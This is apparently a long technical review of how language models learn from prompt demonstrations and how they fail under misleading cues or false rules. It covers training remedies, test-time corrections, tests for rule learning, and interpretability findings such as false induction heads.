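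The strong correlation is also partly arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few chances to be inconsistent. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often a model would give 24 matching answers if its errors on the 24 versions were independent. At 96% accuracy, that would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, far below what they observed. But beating this baseline is less impressive than it looks, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the others, and a model that always got the same 96% of questions right and the other 4% wrong would be 100% consistent.

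The chart study's result is imprecise because it covers only 13 agents. Its correlation of −0.07 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.5, which is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction but not with one as strong as in the other study. That correlation also uses retention rather than accuracy on misleading inputs. The correlation between the agents' clean and misleading accuracy works out to about 0.16, which is still weak.

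High accuracy on a task is decent evidence that a model will give the same answer if the question is reworded, but poor evidence that it will still answer correctly when something in the input points to a wrong answer. Testers have to measure that separately.

### Three ways to train for in-context learning

Training can change both abilities at once. Li and colleagues compared three ways to continue training a base model on prompts that contain demonstrations and a query.

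- MetaICL trains on many different tasks in the same format that the model will see in use. The model learns to work out a rule from the demonstrations and apply it to the query.
- Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels such as "positive" with arbitrary symbols. The label words then give nothing away, so the model has to rely on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.
- J-ICL, short for Jurisdiction In-Context Learning, is Li and colleagues' own method. In some of its training prompts the demonstrated rule applies to the query, and in others it doesn't, for example because the text describes it as private or not in use. The right answer then comes from the established rule.

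J-ICL gives the model feedback only on its final answer. It doesn't label the two kinds of prompt or ask the model to explain its decision. Many prompts come in pairs. In some pairs, both prompts have the same query and right answer, but the demonstrated rule applies in only one. In others, the rule applies in neither, and the two prompts differ in the false rule, the demonstrations or the description.

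To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues used the same underlying tasks and a matched amount of training for all three methods. For Qwen3-14B, the results were as follows:

| Training | ICLEval | Reality Rate | False rule's answer | Established rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.25% | 24.12% | 60.66% | 19.29% |
| MetaICL | 74.02% | 22.32% | 67.91% | 19.51% |
| Symbol Tuning | 77.16% | 8.30% | 76.03% | 6.89% |
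| J-ICL | 78.38% | 36.87% | 55.23% | 32.26% |

In the first three rows, the Reality Rate falls as the ICLEval score rises. Someone who had tested only these would probably conclude that improving a model's in-context learning also makes it more likely to follow false rules. That would be plausible, since both methods reward following the demonstrations and never reward ignoring them.

The point for J-ICL is above and to the right of all three, which shows that the trade-off isn't necessary. It came from what the other methods trained the models to do, and an ablation on Qwen3-8B supports this. When Li and colleagues left out every prompt in which the demonstrated rule didn't apply, the model's ICLEval score was 74.7%, close to the full method's 76.0%. But its Reality Rate was 17.3%, compared with 34.0% for the full method and 27.5% for the base model.

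J-ICL had an advantage, however, because it was the only method whose training included false rules like those in the benchmark, and the same researchers designed both the method and the benchmark. The comparison shows that a model can learn to reject such rules without becoming worse at following valid ones, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misleading prompt. Even after J-ICL, Qwen3-14B gave the false rule's answer more than half the time.

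The results also vary a lot between models. Symbol Tuning sharply lowered the Reality Rate of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B but hardly changed that of Llama3.1-8B, which went from 20.5% to 20.3%. MetaICL lowered the rate slightly for the two Qwen3 models and reduced Llama's to 4.3%. J-ICL raised Llama's rate to 43.3%, the largest gain J-ICL produced on any model. Each combination of model and training method has only one reported result, so it's hard to say how much of this variation comes from the particular training run.

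### When the Reality Rate hides a change

For Qwen3-4B, J-ICL changed the answers but not the Reality Rate:

| Training | ICLEval | Established rule's answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.21% | 20.60% | 53.89% | 25.51% | 27.66% |
| J-ICL | 73.14% | 22.89% | 60.54% | 16.57% | 27.43% |

After J-ICL, the model gave the established rule's answer more often, but this is not evidence of greater robustness, because it also gave the false rule's answer more often. It had become better at carrying out a rule but no better at choosing between the two. Answers that matched neither rule fell by about 9 points, with roughly a quarter of those points going to the established rule and three quarters to the false one. Answers that followed either rule were split in nearly the same proportion before J-ICL, so the Reality Rate stayed flat.

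The drop in Llama3.1-8B's Reality Rate to 4.3% after MetaICL is misleading in the opposite way, because it overstates how much more the model followed false rules. The false rule's share of its answers rose only from 68.5% to 70.3%, while the established rule's share fell from 17.7% to 3.1%. Answers that matched neither rule made up most of the difference, rising from 13.9% to 26.6%. At least on these prompts, MetaICL mainly damaged the model's ability to give the factual answer.

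### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The simplest remedy is a warning. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* reports that a general instruction to check axes, scales and labels raised six agents' average accuracy on misleading charts from 40.8% to 45.6%. Their accuracy on normal charts was 76.4%, but the researchers measured this without the warning, so it is unknown whether the warning lowers accuracy on those charts. The longer guide to checking charts gave one agent only three more successes on misleading charts and four more on normal ones, so the gap between the two didn't shrink.

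Another approach corrects the model's label probabilities. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses "shortcut" to mean a model's reliance on what it already associates with the demonstrations' texts, instead of on how those texts pair with labels. This kind of shortcut is not a planted cue. In the paper's example, GPT-J had to classify the topic of an article about video games, for which the right answer was technology. It answered "business" when the demonstrations were mostly about business matters and "sports" when they leaned towards sport, although the labels and their order were the same in both prompts.

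Their method, in-context calibration, estimates this pull and divides it out. The model predicts the label of each demonstration from the remaining ones, once with the text intact and once with its words shuffled. The average of these predictions is the model's general leaning in that prompt:

> corrected score of a label = the label's probability for the query / its average probability for the demonstrations

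Suppose the model gives a query a 60% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative, but its average for the demonstrations is 70% positive and 30% negative. Dividing each query probability by the matching average gives corrected scores of 0.86 for positive and 1.33 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

Jang and colleagues tested this on 27 datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They scored the answers by macro F1, which weights every label equally and has a maximum of 1. GPT-J's score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 with the usual labels, where prior knowledge helps, and from 0.40 to 0.49 with arbitrary labels, where the model has to learn from the prompt which inputs go with which label. Both scores improved, so the method doesn't simply make the model use the demonstrations more and its prior knowledge less.

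The correction probably wouldn't do much against a planted cue. It depends only on the demonstrations, so it is the same for every query in a prompt. The cue changes the answer only for queries that contain it, so the correction can't undo that change without harming the answers to other queries.

### Training on queries where the cue fails

A more direct remedy is to train a model on prompts whose demonstrations contain a cue that the query often contradicts. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this with small transformers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images. In 90% of the demonstrations of each class, the background matched the bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds.

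With ordinary training, the queries came from the same source as the demonstrations, so relying on the background usually gave the right answer. Every training prompt also posed the same task, so the model memorised it and did not need the demonstrations. Its accuracy was about the same with 512 demonstrations as with two.

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the numbers that represent each image into a different order for every prompt, so that the model had to work out the task afresh each time. They also chose the queries so that half were aligned items and half conflict items. With both changes, the model did better on its weakest group of images than models trained with two standard methods, at almost every number of demonstrations.

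But the model seems to have learned to ignore one particular kind of background, not to work out from the demonstrations which feature to distrust. The researchers made the background more conspicuous by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers for each image. On these images, the model that had trained on the original ones got 100% of the aligned items right and 0% of the conflict items, as would a model that always follows the shortcut. When they asked it to identify the background instead, so that the bird became the misleading cue, its overall accuracy was 54.4%. On new tasks without a misleading cue, it told other pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy.

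Training on more varied tasks helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues built millions of prompts from pictures of 191 kinds of plants and animals, and created a new cue for each prompt by copying some of one class's features into a few examples of the other. The resulting model had never trained on the bird task, but it did about as well on it as the model that had. It still failed completely on the conspicuous backgrounds. In tests that varied the strength of the added pattern, the model handled patterns up to about 40% as large as the average image representation.

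These transformers had 80 million weights and were trained only on such prompts, so a language model might generalise better. Still, the result suggests that a model that improves on conflict items after training on similar ones could score very differently when the cue is stronger or of a different kind.

### Editing the cue at test time

A tester who knows what the cue is can change the query instead of the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of the query for every value the cue can take, run the model on each version, and average its answers. The average doesn't depend on the cue's value in the original query.

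The researchers tested this on shortcuts that models learn from training rather than from demonstrations. In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a closing remark such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, it decides whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the person's gender. They fine-tuned six open models on data in which the cue strongly predicted the answer. In the biographies, for instance, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women.

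For a model that has learned such data perfectly, changing the cue shifts the log-odds of an answer by a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the text contains. Suppose a biography's content alone makes it 80% likely that the person is a paralegal, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model multiplies those odds by 19 if the person is a woman, giving 98.7%, and divides them by 19 if the person is a man, giving 17.4%. The average of the two estimates, 58%, is too cautious, but it still favors paralegal and is the same for women and men. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such averages always rank texts in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the cue.

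The table shows the results for models fine-tuned only on the answers. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the "reversed" test, the cue points to the wrong answer about as often as it pointed to the right answer in training.

| | Cue as in training | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
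| Maths, no edits | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Maths, averaged over edits | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Maths, trained on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, no edits | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, averaged over edits | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, trained on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

The edits removed the gap between the conditions in both tasks, but where the cue had been helpful, they lowered the score by almost 0.29 in maths, compared with only about 0.05 for occupations. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 38.6% to 86.8% for occupations, but in maths it rose from 6.4% to only 52.1%, which is close to guessing. The models could evidently recognise a paralegal without the cue but were poor at checking a proof, and removing the shortcut didn't give them that skill. Training on balanced data worked better in maths, with 71.5% accuracy on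 the reversed test, but it requires labelled examples and access to the weights.

The method should also work for a cue planted in demonstrations, although Matton and colleagues didn't try it. In Tang and colleagues' controls, OPT-13B lost less than 4 points on SST-2 when only the demonstrations contained the trigger sentence, so deleting the sentence from each query would have recovered most of the loss. Identifying the cue is harder, especially when it is something like length or style that can't simply be deleted.

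## Checking whether a rule was learned

A model that does well on both aligned and conflict items is not simply following the cue that the tester varied. It may still not have learned the rule from its prompt, because at least three other explanations fit the same two scores:

- Prior knowledge: the model could already do the task, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could with film reviews, and made little use of the demonstrations.
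- A second cue: the answers follow another surface feature, which agreed with the rule on both sets of items.
- Recall of similar examples: the model gives each query the label of the examples it most resembles, and the test items happened to resemble examples with the right label.

### What having a rule means

A model that has a rule should give the same answer when irrelevant features change. Write r(x) for the part of an input that the rule uses, such as the opinion in a film review. For a model f, this requirement is:

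> if r(x) = r(x′), then f(x) = f(x′)

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, call this property invariance. They show that an invariant model that is correct on its training inputs is also correct on any new input whose relevant part occurred in training, because it must give the new input the same answer as the training input that shares that part.

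Invariance alone doesn't show that a model has learned a rule, since a model that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly invariant. Invariance also doesn't guarantee correct answers on inputs whose relevant part is new. A model that has learned a rule should therefore also be right on combinations of features and input lengths that its examples did not include. If it has learned from four single-digit sums that "?" means addition, it should be able to work out 47 ? 38.

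### Four follow-up tests

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work to run. The middle column shows the result that would be evidence against the model having learned a rule from the prompt.

| Test | Result that counts against a rule | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the demonstrations | Accuracy stays the same | The model may have known the task but not the answer format |
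| Use arbitrary labels or invented words | Accuracy falls to chance | A cue in the demonstrations would still work |
| Change the cue | Accuracy falls on the new conflict items | There may be further cues |
| Hold out combinations of features | Answers follow the most similar demonstrations | Longer or more complex inputs may still fail |

Low accuracy without demonstrations is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model doesn't already know a rule. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested models on turning English statements into questions. Without demonstrations, the models typically put the sentence into the simple past or replied with something like "True" or "No". They may well have known how to form a question but not that the task called for one. An instruction that describes the task without examples would be a fairer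 baseline.

Invented words can make a task harder as well as removing prior knowledge, so a moderate loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. In one of Mueller and colleagues' prompts, the demonstrations wrote out the intermediate steps as Python code, with variable names such as "main_subject". Replacing these names with nonsense words such as "wug" and "dax" lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4's only from 97% to 96%. GPT-4 could evidently work out from the demonstrations what each variable was for, while the older model partly depended on the names.

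### Passing one conflict test and failing the next

Suppose a prompt repeats these two demonstrations several times in random order:

> a large red triangle is hib
>
> a small blue square is fep

The labels are invented, so prior knowledge of them can't help the model. The tester intends colour to be the rule and suspects the model might use shape instead.

| Query | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
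| Aligned: large red triangle | hib | hib | hib |
| First conflict test: large red square | hib | fep | hib |
| First conflict test: small blue triangle | fep | hib | fep |
| Second conflict test: small red triangle | hib | hib | fep |
| Second conflict test: large blue square | fep | fep | hib |

A model that uses only size gets every aligned item and every item in the first conflict test right. This puts it in the top right corner of the plot, where a model that had learned the colour rule would also be. It scores zero on the second conflict test, which separates colour from size.

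Another model might give each query the label of the demonstration with which it shares the most features. This model passes both conflict tests, because only one feature disagrees with colour in each test. It fails on "a small red square", which shares two features with the blue square and only one with the red triangle. Testing all eight combinations of the three features would tell the models apart, because a model that follows colour would get eight right, one that follows resemblance would get six, and one that follows size would get four.

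The demonstrations so far fit a rule based on size or shape as well as the colour rule the tester intended. Adding "a large blue triangle is fep" makes colour the only single feature that predicts the label, because large objects and triangles now occur with both labels. A model that has learned the colour rule should call the small red square "hib", while one that goes by resemblance to the demonstrations should still call it "fep".

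### Rules and resemblance

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) made this contrast measurable in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Rule-based generalization uses the fewest features that separate the categories, while exemplar-based generalization uses many or all features to judge overall similarity to known examples.

In one experiment, they trained a small network to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The irrelevant feature was the word "film". They always tested the network on a combination missing from its training data, reviews with label B that contained the word:

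| Training condition | "Film" in reviews with label A | "Film" in reviews with label B | Accuracy on label B with "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | always | never | 19.7% |
| Zero-shot | never | never | 84% |
| Partial exposure | half the time | never | 30.1% |

("Zero-shot" here means that the word never occurred in training, not that a prompt had no demonstrations.)

The measure of exemplar-based generalization is the difference between the last two rows, about 54 points. It would be zero for a network with a sentiment rule, which could classify the extra reviews without using the word "film". More varied training data made this network much worse. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same effect with photographs of faces. When they removed all the blond women from the training set, a network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men rose from 60% to 75%.

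A large difference shows that the network used a feature it didn't need, but it doesn't prove that the network compares new items with stored ones. With partial exposure, "film" occurs only under label A, so a classifier that counted how often each word occurred with each label would also make mistakes.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to prompts, first using small transformers trained on artificial data. These networks followed the rule every time when the examples were in the training data, but when the examples were in the prompt, they split their answers evenly between the two labels whose examples were equally similar to the query. The prompts also contained a third label, so the even split was not just guessing.

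Chan and colleagues then gave a similar problem to a language model with 70 billion weights. In one version, they labeled a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep" in the demonstrations, then asked the model to name a blue triangle. Each demonstration appeared six times, in shuffled order.

Colour is the only single feature that fits the labels in the prompt, so a rule based on it labels the blue triangle "fep". Resemblance favours neither label, because the blue triangle shares one feature with a "hib" and one with a "fep". The model already tended to generalize by colour, so Chan and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave when the red square was missing from the prompt. It followed colour more often when the red square was included, and it followed shape more often in a version where shape predicted the label. They describe the model as partially rule-based.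 The effect was smaller in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

The small transformers also learned to follow a rule in the prompt once their training included prompts that required one. How in-context learning generalizes therefore depends on training, and a result for one model is weak evidence about a model trained differently.

### Syntax from eight examples

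Mueller and colleagues found a real case of a second cue. In their question task, a model has to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" All eight demonstrations also fit a simpler procedure, moving whichever auxiliary comes first. In the conflict items, the first auxiliary is not the main one:

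| Sentence | Main auxiliary (rule) | First auxiliary | Auxiliary without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak. | Has | Hasn't | Has |
| The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak. | Hasn't | Has | Has |

The test was designed to detect whether models move the first auxiliary. But Mueller and colleagues looked at the errors and found that all ten models had typically moved the auxiliary without "not", wherever it was. A model that always did this would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of the two kinds of sentence. Its accuracy alone would make it look like a model that uses the rule half the time and moves the first auxiliary the other half.

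The demonstrations had not suggested this cue, since half of their verbs were negated. Mueller and colleagues suspect it comes from training, where questions probably begin with "has" more often than with "hasn't". All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on aligned items, but their accuracy on conflict items varied widely. Model size didn't explain the differences, but models trained on a lot of code tended to do better.

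Changing the cue also mattered on HANS, the test of natural language inference. Mueller and colleagues gave the models eight ordinary demonstrations from MNLI and tested three heuristics separately. One relies on shared words. Another accepts any sentence that appears as a continuous string in the first, as "the doctor danced" does in "The actor near the doctor danced". The last accepts any complete clause, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the doctor ran". Accuracy on the conflict items was as follows:

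| Model | Shared words | Continuous string | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 78% | 36% | 3% |

On the matching aligned items, these models scored 84% to 100%. A tester who used only the shared-word items would have concluded that GPT-4 was almost immune to such heuristics. The right answer to every conflict item is "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" may have contributed to the errors. But that tendency alone would probably have lowered the scores in the first column too.

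### Ruling out recall

A model can also recall information from its training data rather than its prompt. In small experiments, researchers can calculate what recall would predict. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences from a fixed number of random processes and compares its predictions with those of two methods. The recall method first identifies which training process produced a sequence, while the general method uses only the frequencies within the sequence. With an intermediate number of processes, the transformer's predictions at first matched the general method, then moved towards recall as training continued.

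Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training data, so researchers test models on tasks that can't have been there. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built such tasks from random sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They ran 1,000 examples for each setting of each task. In the simplest task, a random sequence appears, other random tokens follow, and the model has to continue the sequence when it begins again. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights scored 93% or more, which recall of training text can't explain.

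Harder versions had much less impressive results. These are for Pythia-12B, the largest in the family:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence of ten tokens | 99.9% with no interruption | 70.7% with ten random tokens inserted before the end |
| Copy one word from a list of four | 90.1% for the last word | 22.4% for the second word |
| Give the label of a word in a list | 99.4% with no other words | 66.9% with ten other words |

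Choosing one of the four words at random would give 25% accuracy, so the model had not learned to copy the second word at all. The last task had two labels, so a model that had learned only what the labels were would score 50%.

Copying was also less accurate with rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then stayed about the same. It was similar across model sizes.

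Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, which would work whatever the tokens were. The evidence against memorisation is strong, but the case against an algorithm depends on how reliable an algorithm has to be. People who know long multiplication make more mistakes with longer numbers, and a model might similarly apply a general procedure but make mistakes on rare tokens because it represents them poorly. Accuracy alone can't distinguish an unreliable rule from a collection of partial ones. The tests also covered only models with up to 12 billion weights, so they don't show that the weaknesses persist in the much larger models of 2026.

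### When the remedy is a shortcut

Training a model to avoid one shortcut can teach it another. J-ICL trains models on prompts in which the demonstrated rule sometimes doesn't apply, and words such as "private" or "undeployed" can mark the prompts where it doesn't. A model could do well by learning to ignore the demonstrations whenever it sees such words.

To test whether a model reacts to the word "private" itself, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each of their 3,500 benchmark prompts. One calls the rule private and the other calls it official, but both state that it applies to the query, so the right answer is the same. A model that reacts to the word should follow the demonstrations less often in the "private" version. After J-ICL, Qwen3-8B followed them almost equally often in both versions (within 0.03 percentage points), and 96.77% of its answers were the same in both.

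This is a test of invariance, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the description and always following the demonstrations. The result is informative only because the same model rejects some false rules on the original benchmark.

In a second, less reassuring check, Li and colleagues reworded the statement about where the rule applies without changing its meaning. J-ICL raised the Reality Rate by 6.4 points with the original wording, 7.2 after small edits, 5.0 after changes in sentence order and 3.2 when the new wording had little in common with the old. Some of these differences may be noise, but they suggest that the model learned partly from the wording. Li and colleagues say their checks don't establish that the model reasons fully abstractly about when a rule applies.

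### Planted signals in trained models

Yang, Li and colleagues planted cues in training data instead of prompts. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out every step and keeping only the last digit of each result. One kind of model had access to all the earlier steps, while the other had access only to the part it was working on, so the planted cue was hidden from it.

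In one of the six designs, the model first works out a digit z, then computes z⁴ + y. The training data always uses a y that makes the answer equal z. For example, if z is 3, z⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and y is 2, so the answer is 3. A model can get this right by copying z from its earlier steps. When the test changes y to 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

Across the six designs, models that saw every step scored 99.7% to 100% on new expressions like those in training, but 0.3% to 14.7% when the cue no longer matched the answer. Their shortcut rate was 69.7% to 99.3%. Models with the restricted view scored 86.0% to 99.7% on the same test. One cue was whether the answer came at an even or odd position in the written steps, which few testers would think to vary.

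A similar failure appeared on longer inputs, even without a planted cue. Both kinds of model trained on solutions of up to 595 tokens and scored 99.6% on new solutions in the upper half of that range. On solutions 25% to 50% longer than the limit, accuracy was 99.3% with the restricted view and 24.5% with the full one. These are small models trained for a single task, so the figures don't carry over to prompted language models. But they do show that accuracy on familiar inputs can be weak evidence of which rule a model has learned.

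### Dataset cues or memory

Models often answer inference questions correctly even after testers remove all the nouns. They might have memorised the original questions, or they might use cues that remain, such as "not" in the second sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested both explanations on eight language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They measured the share of above-chance performance that each system kept, so 100% means no loss and 0% means a fall to chance.

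With nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, dropped less between the two, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. For the models whose training text they could search or approximate, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that the damage lowered accuracy less on items with familiar source text.

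Their best evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. They compared 168 items in the style of MNLI with 148 written to avoid its best-known cues:

| Words removed | Share kept, MNLI style | Share kept, without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

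The order reverses in the second row because the words removed there include "not", "never" and other small words that carry the cues. Memory of the items can't explain either row. The comparison is imperfect because a single volunteer checked most of the items and the second sentences were longer in the set without cues.

Prior knowledge can produce the same robustness. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions themselves contained no useful cues, so the models probably already knew many of the answers.

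A model may be able to use a cue in a damaged sentence without depending on it in an undamaged one. All eight language models scored 93% to 98% on the undamaged new items that lacked the known cues, so they could evidently draw the inference without them. Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI items doesn't show whether they drew the inference there or used the cues.

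## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine the calculations behind an answer as well as the answer itself. They can also change those calculations and see how this affects the answer.

A transformer passes the prompt through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. The attention heads in each layer bring in information from other tokens, while the rest of the layer uses units called neurons to process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

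The studies below use four methods:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the right label, from the numbers at one layer.
- The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.
- Ablation switches a part off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average.
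- Patching replaces a part's output with what the same part produced for a different prompt.

Probes and the logit lens only read the model's activations, so their evidence is correlational. Ablation and patching change the computation and can show that a part of the model affects its answer.

### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat the token that came next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It can find "sat" because a head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before.

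Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a prompt of labelled reviews, a looser version of this process could find reviews that resemble the query and copy their labels. The paper's evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

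### Critical layers

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to compare prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted ones. Accuracy was about the same for both in the early layers. The two accuracies then diverged, typically rising with correct labels and falling with permuted ones. They call the layers where the accuracies diverge "critical layers". In GPT-J, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

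To test whether later attention heads were responsible, the researchers set the output of every head to zero after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. Each accuracy below has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 54.19% | 54.09% | 41.97% | 46.09% |
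| GPT-J (6 billion) | 65.54% | 64.46% | 37.42% | 47.58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 61.68% | 60.86% | 45.19% | 44.44% |

On a plot of accuracy with correct labels against accuracy with wrong labels, GPT-J moves up by 10 points and left by about 1, while GPT2-XL moves up by 4. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, hardly moves. These results are therefore causal evidence about late heads in GPT-J, but weaker evidence about larger models.

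With the late heads turned off, GPT-J's gap between the two conditions shrinks from 28.1 to 16.9 points. Only attention heads carry information between tokens, so the information behind the remaining gap must have reached the query by layer 16. This fits the position of the critical layer, where about half of the gap has formed.

The increase may have come from GPT-J relying more on prior knowledge rather than becoming better at learning a rule from the prompt. One of Halawi and colleagues' checks supports this explanation. For the film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which don't indicate sentiment. After incorrect demonstrations, stopping early gave better-than-random accuracy with the original labels but not with the letters.

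### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels. They scored each head by how much attention it pays, when the model reaches the query, to the labels of demonstrations from the query's own class:

> score = attention to labels of the same class − attention to labels of other classes / (number of labels − 1)

Halawi and colleagues used a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals to select GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. These heads, which they call false induction heads, also strongly raised the probability of the false label relative to the true one, whereas random sets of five heads had almost no such effect on average.

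Switching off the five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly after correct demonstrations. Removing five random heads barely helped. This is good causal evidence that the five heads contribute to the errors, and the effect carries over from the toy task to real ones. When only half of the labels were wrong, the same ablation closed 15% of the gap on average. It closed 66% on a collection of poems but widened the gap by 20% on SICK, an inference task.

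The 61% that remains could come from other heads that have the same effect. Part of it could also come from the ablation itself, as Halawi and colleagues point out, because setting a head's output to zero can give later layers values unlike any they normally receive.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of attention heads that can substitute for one another. The prompts contained eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these items right. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention output of three of the 16 layers with that from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 under the balanced prompt. But switching off the heads that most directly promoted "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero. So when switching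 off a head changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the head plays no part.

Liu also argues that Llama-3.2-1B computes the right answer and then overrides it. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens favoured "dog" on nearly 100% of the items after both kinds of prompt. By layer 14, this fell to 0% after the all-"cat" prompt. But the accuracy measure covers only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every description would also score 100%. When Liu reversed the two labels, the final answers collapsed in the same way, but that doesn't show what the middle layers represent.

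### Two rules in the middle layers

Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operator at every layer of four models. When a prompt contained one wrong example, such as one subtraction among three additions, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operator, most clearly from the early to middle layers.

The logit lens test, in which the prompt asked the model to name the operation, gave a different result. Neither operator had a noticeable probability in the early layers, and a preference appeared only late. At the latest layer in Jiao and colleagues' main case, the wrong example lowered the correct operator's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong one's from 0.00 to 0.22. They conclude that models first represent both rules and choose between them later.

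The probes are weaker evidence for the first half of this claim than they seem. Jiao and colleagues trained them to detect whether an operator occurred at least once in the demonstrations. A positive result for subtraction therefore shows that the model's activations contain a trace of the subtraction example, but not that the model represents subtraction as a possible rule for the query.

Other experiments confirm that a model need not use what a probe can read:

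- In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three properties of a sequence of brackets, including how deeply they were nested. Removing the numbers that encoded depth had almost no effect on the model's performance. Blocking its attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it.
- *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.
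- *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that found the correct value 73.9% of the time on questions the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the chance rate.

A powerful enough probe may also learn the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard precaution, which is to train the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If that probe also does well, success on the real labels may come from memorising words.

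### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues went on to test their account by switching off attention heads. They selected two kinds.

Vulnerability heads pay a lot of attention to one demonstration and change their output sharply when that demonstration is wrong:

> vulnerability score = attention to a demonstration × relative change in the head's output when it is wrong

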